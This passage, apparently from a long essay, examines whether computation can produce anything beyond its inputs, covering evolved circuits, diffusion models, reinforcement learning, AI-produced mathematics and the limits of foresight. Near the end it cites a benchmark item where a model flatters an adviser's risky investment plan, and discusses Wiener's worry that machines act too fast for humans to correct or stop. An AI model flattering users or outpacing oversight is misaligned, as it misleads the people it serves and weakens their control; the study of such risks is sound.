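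A system can pass this test even if its set of possible outputs never grows. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are at most about 1.7 × 10^172 positions. Hughes and colleagues still count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human players, because during training it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. Their definition depends on whether an observer can foresee the outputs, while Cariani's is closer to a test of whether existing concepts can describe them.

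### Systems that build their own tools

Some working systems resemble the drawing program. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, which uses a language model to play the computer game Minecraft. The model sets itself tasks and writes code to carry them out. Voyager adds working code to a library of skills, and later skills can call earlier ones. The library grows during play, although the set of actions available in the game stays fixed.

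In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. It tests each edited version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to edit again. On one set of tasks, the share it solved rose from 20% to 50%, partly because it had written better tools for editing files. The language model that proposed the edits and the method of scoring them stayed the same.

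Both systems add subroutines but no primitives, so Banzhaf and colleagues could call them innovative and Cariani could not. In practice, the difference between adding subroutines and adding primitives may matter less than it seems. A processor's basic instructions already allow every program that fits in memory, but an agent with a good library of subroutines can reach programs that it would hardly ever find by combining single instructions.

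### A circuit that used more than its wiring

The best evidence for new primitives comes from experiments in which researchers evolved real electronic circuits. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996), Thompson used a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure. He evolved the 1,800 bits that set a square of 100 cells. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and a different one for a 10 kHz tone.

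An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or external components. Thompson allowed neither, although each cell responded in a few nanoseconds and the waves were about a hundred thousand times slower. Many people thought the task was impossible.

He started with 50 random settings and tried each one on the chip itself for about five seconds. The fitness function rewarded a large difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. At first, the best circuit gave a constant 5 volts. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks.

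To see which cells mattered, Thompson held as many as he could at constant values without spoiling the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. He suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The evolved circuit relied on physical behaviour of the transistors beyond the logic that the chip's designers had meant the cells to perform.

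### An oscillator experiment that produced a radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Layzell built a board on which a computer could connect ten transistors in many ways, and set a target of 25 kHz. He supplied no capacitors, which engineers usually use to time an oscillator.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so in early trials the search had no partial successes to improve on. Layzell therefore changed the fitness function to also reward a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of 20 runs then produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Nobody could say exactly how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%, and a simulation that included the stray capacitance the researchers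 expected did not oscillate at all.

Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The printed circuit board's tracks served as an aerial, connected to a switch that had a very high resistance because it was open, though nobody had intended either the tracks or the switch to be part of a receiver.

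Other circuits depended on equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while an oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was unplugged.

### An open output space or an incomplete list of inputs

In Thompson's experiment, the evolutionary program could only produce strings of 1,800 bits. There are about 7 × 10^541 such strings, and that set was fixed from the start. If "inputs" means everything that determines the output, the radio waves and the current through the oscilloscope were also inputs, though the researchers had not counted them.

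The oscilloscope example supports this reading. Once the researchers knew the oscilloscope mattered, they modeled it as a resistance in a simulation, and the simulated circuit worked.

Bird and Layzell don't think anyone could have completed the list in advance. Whoever writes a simulation has to decide which features of the surroundings to include and how each affects the circuit, and the simulated circuit can respond only to those features. On a real board, the circuit itself determines which features matter. Bird and Layzell regard the radio as only the second device to have constructed a new sensor in roughly the way living things do, after an electrochemical ear that the cybernetician Gordon Pask built in the 1950s. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), Bird, Layzell and colleagues use Cariani's categories to describe both devices, which they say built their sensors independently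 of a human designer.

Independence may be too strong a word here, since Layzell built the board and chose to reward loud signals, which gave an advantage to circuits that acted as receivers. But he didn't choose radio waves as something for the circuits to sense. Anyone listing what the circuits could respond to would have left out radio before the experiment and had to add it afterwards. The physical system had gained a new primitive in Cariani's sense, although the program that evolved it had only produced another string of bits.

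### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In 2022, Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a more general argument that algorithms can't find new uses for things. It goes roughly like this:

1. What a thing can be used for depends on who is using it, what they want and what else is at hand. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or hold a door shut.
2. The number of uses is therefore indefinite, and there is no natural order in which to go through them.
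3. One use doesn't imply another. Nobody can deduce from the fact that a screwdriver turns screws that it will hold a door.
4. An algorithm can only work through possibilities that its definitions and rules already cover. So no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver, or find one that its rules don't cover.

Bird and Layzell make a similar argument about sensors. They cite the biologist Richard Lewontin, who said that the world can be divided into infinitely many ecological niches, and that we know which divisions are real niches only once an organism lives in them.

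One reply to this argument is that the list of all texts of 1,000 tokens, which a short program can print, already describes every use that anyone could explain in 1,000 tokens. Bundy makes a similar point about rugby, that whatever changes the rules is exploring some larger space that already existed.

But the list doesn't show which of the uses it describes work. It also contains instructions for opening the tin with a feather, so someone has to pick out a set of instructions and try it on a tin. Layzell's board had always allowed the settings that turned it into a radio, but they were useful to the search only because there were computers nearby and the fitness function rewarded the signal.

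This answer supports the claim that nobody can list the uses in advance, but not the claim that algorithms can't find them. For example, no program can list all the programs that run forever, but it is easy to write one that identifies many of them. A search can find a use without a list, as Cully's did when it found that a robot could walk on its elbows.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that the simulator already contained the elbows, the ground and the rules for how they meet, so the search stayed within the possibilities it was given. That describes the robot fairly, but it is harder to apply to the radio, where an ordinary evolutionary algorithm found a use for circuit-board tracks that nobody had written into it. They could still attribute the discovery to the physical board and the laboratory, and say that only people recognized the result as a radio. Their claim would then apply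 only to programs that cannot try things out in the world.

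## What trained models produce beyond their training data

Layzell's circuits could pick up a radio signal because they ran on a physical board in a laboratory. Image generators and language models mostly learn from examples that people collected beforehand, which are a more limited source.

Critics often say that such a model can only repeat its training data. This is a narrower claim than the containment claim, which also counts the training program, the random numbers and the user's prompt as inputs. It could be false in three ways:

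- A model may produce something that is not among its examples, such as a new picture.
- It may do a task better than anyone whose work is among its examples.
- Further training may give it an ability that it lacked before.

New outputs are easy to produce, as Ashby's example of the doodling child showed, but it is harder to explain why trained models produce new outputs that make sense.

### Why a perfect image model would only copy

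A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. During training, a program fades each image and adds random noise in many small steps until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse the process by estimating, at each step, how to change the pixels so that the noisy image becomes more probable. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network's changes until the noise is gone.

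Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, start from the fact that a network that learned this task perfectly would never produce anything new. Every noisy picture in training started as one of the training images, so the ideal change pulls the current picture x towards each training image y, in proportion to the probability that x started as y:

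s(x) = the sum, over all training images y, of W(y | x) × (√a·y − x) / (1 − a).

Here W(y | x) is that probability, and a measures how clean the picture is, from 1 for the original image to 0 for pure noise.

The pull strengthens itself. If the only two training images are a black pixel (−1) and a white pixel (1), a pixel with the value 0.3 has a 70% probability of having started out white when a is 0.5, and a 99.7% probability when a is 0.9. The pixel therefore moves towards white, which makes white even more probable, until the pixel is exactly white. With full-sized pictures, the same feedback ends at a single training image.

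So a diffusion model that produces anything original must have failed to learn its task perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know why this failure leads to useful output.

### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images. These networks compute the change to each pixel from a small window around it, and they apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best changes that a network with these limits could make.

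If the network's only constraint were to use the same rule everywhere, it could produce its training images and shifted copies of them. If its only constraint were to use small windows, it could combine patches from different training images, but each patch would stay in its original position. With both constraints, a patch from anywhere in any training image can appear anywhere in the new picture. Neighbouring patches still have to fit together, because each pixel takes its value from the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

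In the paper's simplest example, the training set is one black picture and one white one, and the network sees a window of 3 × 3 pixels. A perfect learner could produce only those two pictures. The limited network can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of the window centred on it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick meet this condition, because at least six of the nine pixels in each window match the centre. On a 32 × 32 picture whose edges wrap around, there are 4,870,846 ways to draw such stripes (counting the two plain pictures), and many other patterns also meet the condition.

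Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on networks trained with small pictures of digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They measured how large a window the trained networks used at each stage, set the window in their formula to match, and gave the formula and the network the same starting noise. They then compared the two resulting pictures using r², where 1 means perfect agreement. The median score was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the dataset.

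The formula also reproduced a well-known fault of image generators. Networks trained on images of clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs, and the formula produced them too when it started from the same noise. In the last stages the window is less than about 5 pixels wide, so one side of a garment forms without any information about how many legs are on the other side.

For these small networks, the containment claim mostly holds, even for pictures that look nothing like any training image. Someone with the training images and the starting noise can calculate nearly the whole picture without training a network. They still need a computer, because the calculation compares every window with every patch in the training set at every step.

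The theory is less accurate for larger image generators. Many of them also use attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. On 100 pictures from one such network, the median agreement with the theory's predictions was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only copies training images. The network often seemed to cut a recognizable object out of the patchwork that the theory predicted. Kamb and Ganguli left explaining this to future work.

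Researchers were still working on the question in 2026. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) addresses the network's design, and *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) calls for a new explanation of how these models go beyond their examples. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) cites Zheng Dai and David Gifford's *Nature Communications* article, *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. A picture made from hundreds of patches would be hard to attribute to any one source.

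### Outplaying the players in the data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate the players in a set of recorded chess games, and found that it sometimes played better than any of them. They traced this to low-temperature sampling, and proved that such sampling can have this effect.

The temperature T controls how a model picks from its options. The model picks a move with probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the probability it learned for that move. At T = 1 it imitates the players' habits, including their mistakes. At lower temperatures it picks the most popular move more often.

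In some position, 40% of the players might choose the best move while the rest split evenly among three mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies picks the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 57% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.25. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the best move every time, although most of the players it learned from chose one of the mistakes.

Low-temperature sampling works like a vote. Imagine three independent advisers who each answer yes-or-no questions and are right 60% of the time. The majority is right in two cases:

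1. All three are right, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216.
2. Exactly two are right. There are three ways to choose the one who is wrong, so the probability is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.

The total is 0.648, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single adviser. With 11 advisers it would be right about 75% of the time, and with 101 about 98%.

Voting doesn't always help. If all three advisers learned from the same faulty book and always agree, their majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as each adviser alone. Voting makes things worse when advisers are usually wrong. If each of the three is right 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time. Weaker advisers can also outvote an expert. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than asking the expert alone.

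The same limits apply to chess. If most players fall into the same trap, a low temperature makes the model fall into it every time. The model also can't find a good move by taking a vote among players if hardly any of them play it. AlphaZero could find such moves because it learned from the results of its own games rather than human games.

So the game records as a whole contained better play than any single player had shown. The players' individual errors hid it, much as the genetic differences between neighbours hid the map of Europe.

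### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Language models can also learn from the results of their own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches the model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

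Their usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Since p is unknown, researchers sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. A model's score on a set of problems is its average pass@k across them.

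In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare base models from several families with the same models after reinforcement learning, on problems from mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt at a problem, but the base models did better when each had many attempts.

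A made-up example with 100 problems shows how this can happen:

| Model | Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on every problem | 5% | 99% |
| Trained model | 90% on 60 problems, 0.01% on the other 40 | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants an answer on the first attempt, but it almost never solves 40 problems that its base model would solve about once in 20 attempts.

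Yue and colleagues also report that the base models could already generate the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

High scores at large k may partly reflect luck. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Guessing matters much less for proofs and for programs that have to pass many tests.

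### What it means for a solution to be outside a model's range

A language model gives every possible text, including every correct solution, a probability above zero, so pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. If a model's range includes everything it could possibly write, the base model's range already includes every solution, and no training could extend it.

To be useful, the word "range" has to refer to what is probable. If a proof needs ten unusual steps and the base model has a 1% chance of taking each one, it finds the proof once in 10^20 attempts. At a billion attempts per second, that would take about 3,000 years on average. If training raises the chance of each step to 50%, the model needs about 1,000 attempts. Anyone with limited time would say that it has gained an ability. (With a 64-bit seed, the base model might never find the proof at all, because there are fewer than 10^20 seeds.)

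Anyone who claims that a problem is outside a model's range should therefore report how many attempts the model had. If the model failed 1,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 0.3%.

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can do more than Yue and colleagues found. *ProRL* (2025) reports new abilities from prolonged reinforcement learning, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports the same from training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems.

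Longer or better-ordered training might help because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. If a problem needs two steps, and the model takes each of them once in 1,000 attempts, it solves the problem once in a million attempts, and training will probably never produce a success. If the model first practises on easier problems that need only one of the steps, it may learn to take each step half the time. It then solves the harder problem in a quarter of its attempts, and further training can raise that rate.

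The results don't necessarily contradict each other, because they come from different training methods. The dispute was still unresolved in mid-2026, and a single answer is unlikely to hold for every method, kind of problem and value of k.

### A literature search that looked like a discovery

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer a different test because their solutions can't be in the training data, but researchers first have to make sure that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant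 only that he didn't know of a solution.

Less than a year later, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem of Erdős about points in the plane. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss Bloom's earlier list of solved problems. They accept that some of these solutions were a turning point, but point out that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't reveal the cost or how much people helped. So they set up a controlled test.

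### Sixty-eight open problems

Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a person who settled it could publish in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The model worked without human help or internet access and had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

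Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

They also gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it settled five conjectures:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
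| #126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| #571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and settled none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Astra had only two to five attempts at each of those 56 conjectures, too few to rule out that it could settle them. Even a model that succeeds 60% of the time will fail three times in a row in about one case out of 16. Astra's success rate on most of the conjectures is surely much lower than that, but the test can't show how much lower. Likewise, one failure by GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't prove that it could never settle #74.

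Problem #1 is an example. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős, who first worked on the question in 1931, asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

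### How new the proofs are

Nobody had published a proof of any of the 68 conjectures when the test began, so the models couldn't have memorized one. The ideas in the proofs could still have come from the training data. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an old method. Experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

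After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think Astra's six disproofs of #74 use three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of #126 also use three. This is a little evidence that Astra had not just stored one argument for each problem, because it would then probably have repeated that argument. However, its two disproofs of #1 are essentially the same.

Like the proof about Robbins algebras, all these proofs follow logically from axioms, and in that sense the inputs already contained them. Erdős and his colleagues also had the axioms, but they expected the opposite answer to #74.

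The number of solved conjectures has since risen quickly. The test's website, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### The 722 manuscripts

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of new results from an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

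Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in this release had a computer-checked proof in Lean by late November. For the rest, readers depend on OpenAI's own checks and on any mathematicians who have studied the papers.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found them.

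OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says the group confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's role of advising on publication.

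Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can run the model themselves. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

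Even a correct proof may teach people little at first. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Bloom's summaries of Astra's proofs are meant as placeholders until experts properly understand the proofs.

### What a check in Lean leaves open

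When Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but someone still has to confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about. In Epoch's test, the organizers fixed the statements in advance, Bloom checked the ones that a program had translated for the test, and a separate checker rejected any submission that changed a statement.

Without such a procedure, a Lean proof can differ from the paper it accompanies, as happened with OpenAI's best-known result. In September 2026, the company published a solution, with a proof in Lean, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof solves the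 problem, but in a different way from the paper. OpenAI says the model may have found two distinct proofs.

A more serious disagreement is over a claim, made on 26 October, that the model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of physicists at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript private, then released it. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee mainly checked whether the Lean version agrees with the text. He rejects the claim, made by some, that the work solves half of the prize problem, and he sees few of the new ideas he thinks a solution will need. Lean can't settle this, because he and OpenAI disagree about what the statements mean in physics.

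It can also be unclear which ideas went into a result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, part of the solution was literally among the inputs.

Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their test measures whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find good ones, which is harder in much of mathematics. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suspect that the model posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

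## What designers can and cannot foresee

The mathematicians who suspected OpenAI's model of posing its own questions wanted to know what the people behind a computation had thought of in advance. The same issue arises if the containment claim is taken to mean that whoever supplied the inputs can foresee the output, because the inputs fix it. Whether that follows depends on what the person has to foresee.

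### Four things a designer might foresee

A program reads a positive whole number. It halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It repeats this until it reaches 1, then prints how many steps it took. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1, so it prints 8.

The author of this program might want to foresee:

- **The set of possible outputs.** This is easy. A starting number of 2^k takes exactly k steps, so every whole number from 0 upwards is a reachable output.
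- **A property that the outputs share.** A single step can at best halve the number, so any starting number above 1,000 takes at least 10 steps.
- **The particular output.** Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111. Nobody knows a general formula, so the author has to work through the steps.
- **The explanation.** The author can write down all the numbers on the way from 27 to 1, which climb as high as 9,232. The list doesn't explain why 27 takes eleven times as many steps as 26.

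The Collatz conjecture is that a certain program stops for every starting number. Nobody has proved it, even though the program fits in a few lines.

People can have one kind of foresight without the others. The author of a two-label image classifier knows both possible outputs but not which label a photograph will get. Someone who has seen the program print 111 for 27 can predict that it will do so again without being able to explain why. Watson and Ficici could explain their spinning robots only after evolution had produced them.

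Wiener's evidence against Samuel was that Samuel could not predict his program's particular moves. But a person can know that a machine is safe by knowing that no output has some dangerous property, without predicting every output. Even if Samuel had lost every game to his program, he could still have known that it would only move checkers.

### Turing's surprises

Turing replied to Lovelace in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. Delacroix (2021) points out in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that these surprises came from his own incomplete or hurried calculations, which the machine corrected. Turing went further in a 1951 BBC broadcast, where he was inclined to say that a machine had originated something if a program led it to do "something interesting which we had not anticipated".

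Delacroix objects that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, and that surprising someone is neither sufficient nor necessary for originating something. A rainbow can surprise people, although it originates nothing. A friend's original theorem may surprise nobody who knows the friend.

She separates trivial surprises, which are just failed predictions, from those that make people reconsider how they understand something. Her example of the second kind is move 37, which AlphaGo played in a 2016 match and whose value no Go expert had anticipated. She still credits the experts with the originating, because they recognized that the move undermined strategic assumptions they all shared. She thinks originating something requires trying to challenge people's expectations while remaining intelligible to them. This takes an ability to interpret those expectations, which in her view machines lacked in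 2021.

Delacroix is right that Turing changed the subject. Turing's reply still counts against the claim that people can foresee whatever they program, because a surprised person did not foresee the result. However, it shows only that he *did not* foresee it. If he could have got the right answer by calculating more carefully, he could have foreseen it, and his example is weak evidence of any limits on foresight. Move 37 is better evidence, since Go experts had spent their careers thinking about such positions.

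### The Lovelace test

In 2001, Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter criterion, the Lovelace test, which Marks later used against evolutionary programs. A machine passes if it produces an output and neither its designer nor anyone else with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out hardware faults. Turing's criterion was based on whether the output could be predicted rather than explained.

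One objection is that the test measures the designer's ignorance. Thompson could not fully explain his evolved circuit. If a physicist had explained it the following year, an identical circuit built after that would have failed the test that the first one passed. Delacroix similarly objects that Turing's criterion makes originality depend wholly on the person judging the output, and she says Bringsjord and his colleagues share this focus.

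The test also leaves unclear what counts as an explanation. With enough time, a person could trace any digital program step by step. If a trace is an explanation, no digital program can pass. Otherwise, the test needs a standard for how short or illuminating an explanation must be, and the 111 steps of the Collatz sequence from 27 to 1 show how hard it would be to set one.

Being unable to explain an output can still matter a great deal in practice, because a designer who doesn't know why a program gave a good answer has little reason to expect the next one to be good.

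### Rice's theorem

Designers who cannot predict each output may hope to prove that all the outputs share some property, such as not revealing a password. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that limits this hope. It applies to properties of what a program prints for each input, not to properties of the program's text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

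The proof relies on Turing's earlier result about halting. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program would halt on any given input. Someone could write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist.

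Now suppose somebody claims to have a checker that can tell whether any program ever prints the word "fire".

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P on x without printing anything and then prints "fire".
3. If P halts on x, Q prints "fire". If P runs forever, Q prints nothing.
4. The checker's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P halts on x. No program can reveal this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

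The same trick works for other properties. If a program that never prints anything lacks the property, Q should end by imitating a program that has it, and vice versa.

### What Rice's theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove things about individual programs, and many of these proofs are easy. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" never prints "fire".

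Designers can also write a program so that the proof is easy. They might send everything a complicated program prints through a final stage that replaces each "fire" with four asterisks. Nobody needs to understand the rest of the program to prove that the word will never appear. (The proof is worth doing. A final stage that simply deleted the word would turn "fifirere" into "fire".)

Designers can also use a restricted programming language in which every loop's number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, so every program halts. A machine with a fixed memory must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat, so in principle someone could determine its behaviour by running it long enough. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, but the run could take too long to be practical.

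People have verified large programs too. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly.

Whether a language model halts is rarely hard to foresee, because it does a limited amount of computing for each token. But it accepts far too many prompts to test them all. A proof could in principle cover every prompt at once, but somebody would first have to state the property exactly, which is simple for "never prints this password" and very hard for "never gives harmful advice".

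### Computations without a shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Rule 15, one of the cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues used, does not fit this definition. At each step, it shifts the pattern one place and swaps 0s and 1s. If it runs for a million steps on a row of 64 cells whose ends join to form a ring, the pattern goes round exactly 15,625 times and swaps an even number of times, so we can tell without running the rule that the row will look just as it did at the start.

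Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for rule 30 or proved that none exists. Proofs of irreducibility for particular, natural examples are rare.

Huneman (2012), in *Determinism, predictability and open-ended evolution*, defends a closely related notion, computational incompressibility, as an objective form of unpredictability. If a process has no shortcut, nobody can have one, however clever or well informed they are. Incompressibility therefore avoids a common criticism of accounts of emergence, that they merely describe what observers don't know. The Lovelace test lacks this advantage because its result can change when the designer learns more.

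Huneman stresses that such unpredictability is compatible with determinism and does not rule out every kind of prediction. Scientists who study complex systems can run simulations with many different settings, compare the results, and make qualitative predictions, such as which kind of pattern will appear, without predicting its details. In terms of the four things a designer might foresee, irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the particular output, but the designer can often still foresee some shared property.

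If designers have all the inputs, they may be able to learn even the particular output in advance by running a copy of the program on a faster computer. Irreducibility means they can't skip steps, but it doesn't limit how fast the steps run. They can't learn the output in advance when it depends on inputs that arrive only during use, such as an opponent's next move.

### Understanding that comes too late

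Wiener's argument from speed doesn't require irreducibility. Even if people eventually understand a machine, he wrote, their criticism may have no effect "until long after it is relevant". Similarly, a driver who knows how to brake will still hit a wall if he reacts too late.

He added that the power to intervene is useless without information about when to use it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, yet be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. Likewise, people may be able to switch a machine off but not know until too late that they should.

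A program can make decisions far faster than a person can check them, even when each decision is simple. If it makes 1,000 decisions a second and a reviewer needs a minute for each, checking one second of its work takes almost 17 hours.

Wiener's argument is weaker where people can slow the machine down or make it wait for approval before it does anything irreversible. He was concerned with operations too fast and irrevocable for that. For those, he said, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. They need to foresee what its actions will have in common, because they won't have time to correct each one.

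### What a fixed list of answers achieves

Designers can foresee outputs more easily if they allow fewer of them. For example, a program that runs a language model can set the probability of every forbidden token to zero and choose among the rest. Designers can make the set of possible outputs as small as they like, and its limits hold no matter what the model has learned.

A fixed list of answers rules out any others, but it doesn't prevent a wrong choice from the list. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) test models with questions that each have four fixed answers, only one of which shows the bad behaviour they are looking for. In one question, a financial adviser wants the model to agree that putting all his savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move. Three of the answers recommend caution or a more balanced plan, while the bad answer praises his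 instinct.

A fixed list can even make the wrong answer more likely. Suppose an unrestricted model would choose one of the three cautious answers 55% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time. The other 25% of the time, it would write something else, such as a question about the adviser's age and debts. If the program allows only the four listed answers, it removes all the others, including the sensible ones. Scaling up the remaining probabilities to total 100% then raises the flattering answer's share to 20/75, or about 27%.

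### Confined text and unconfined effects

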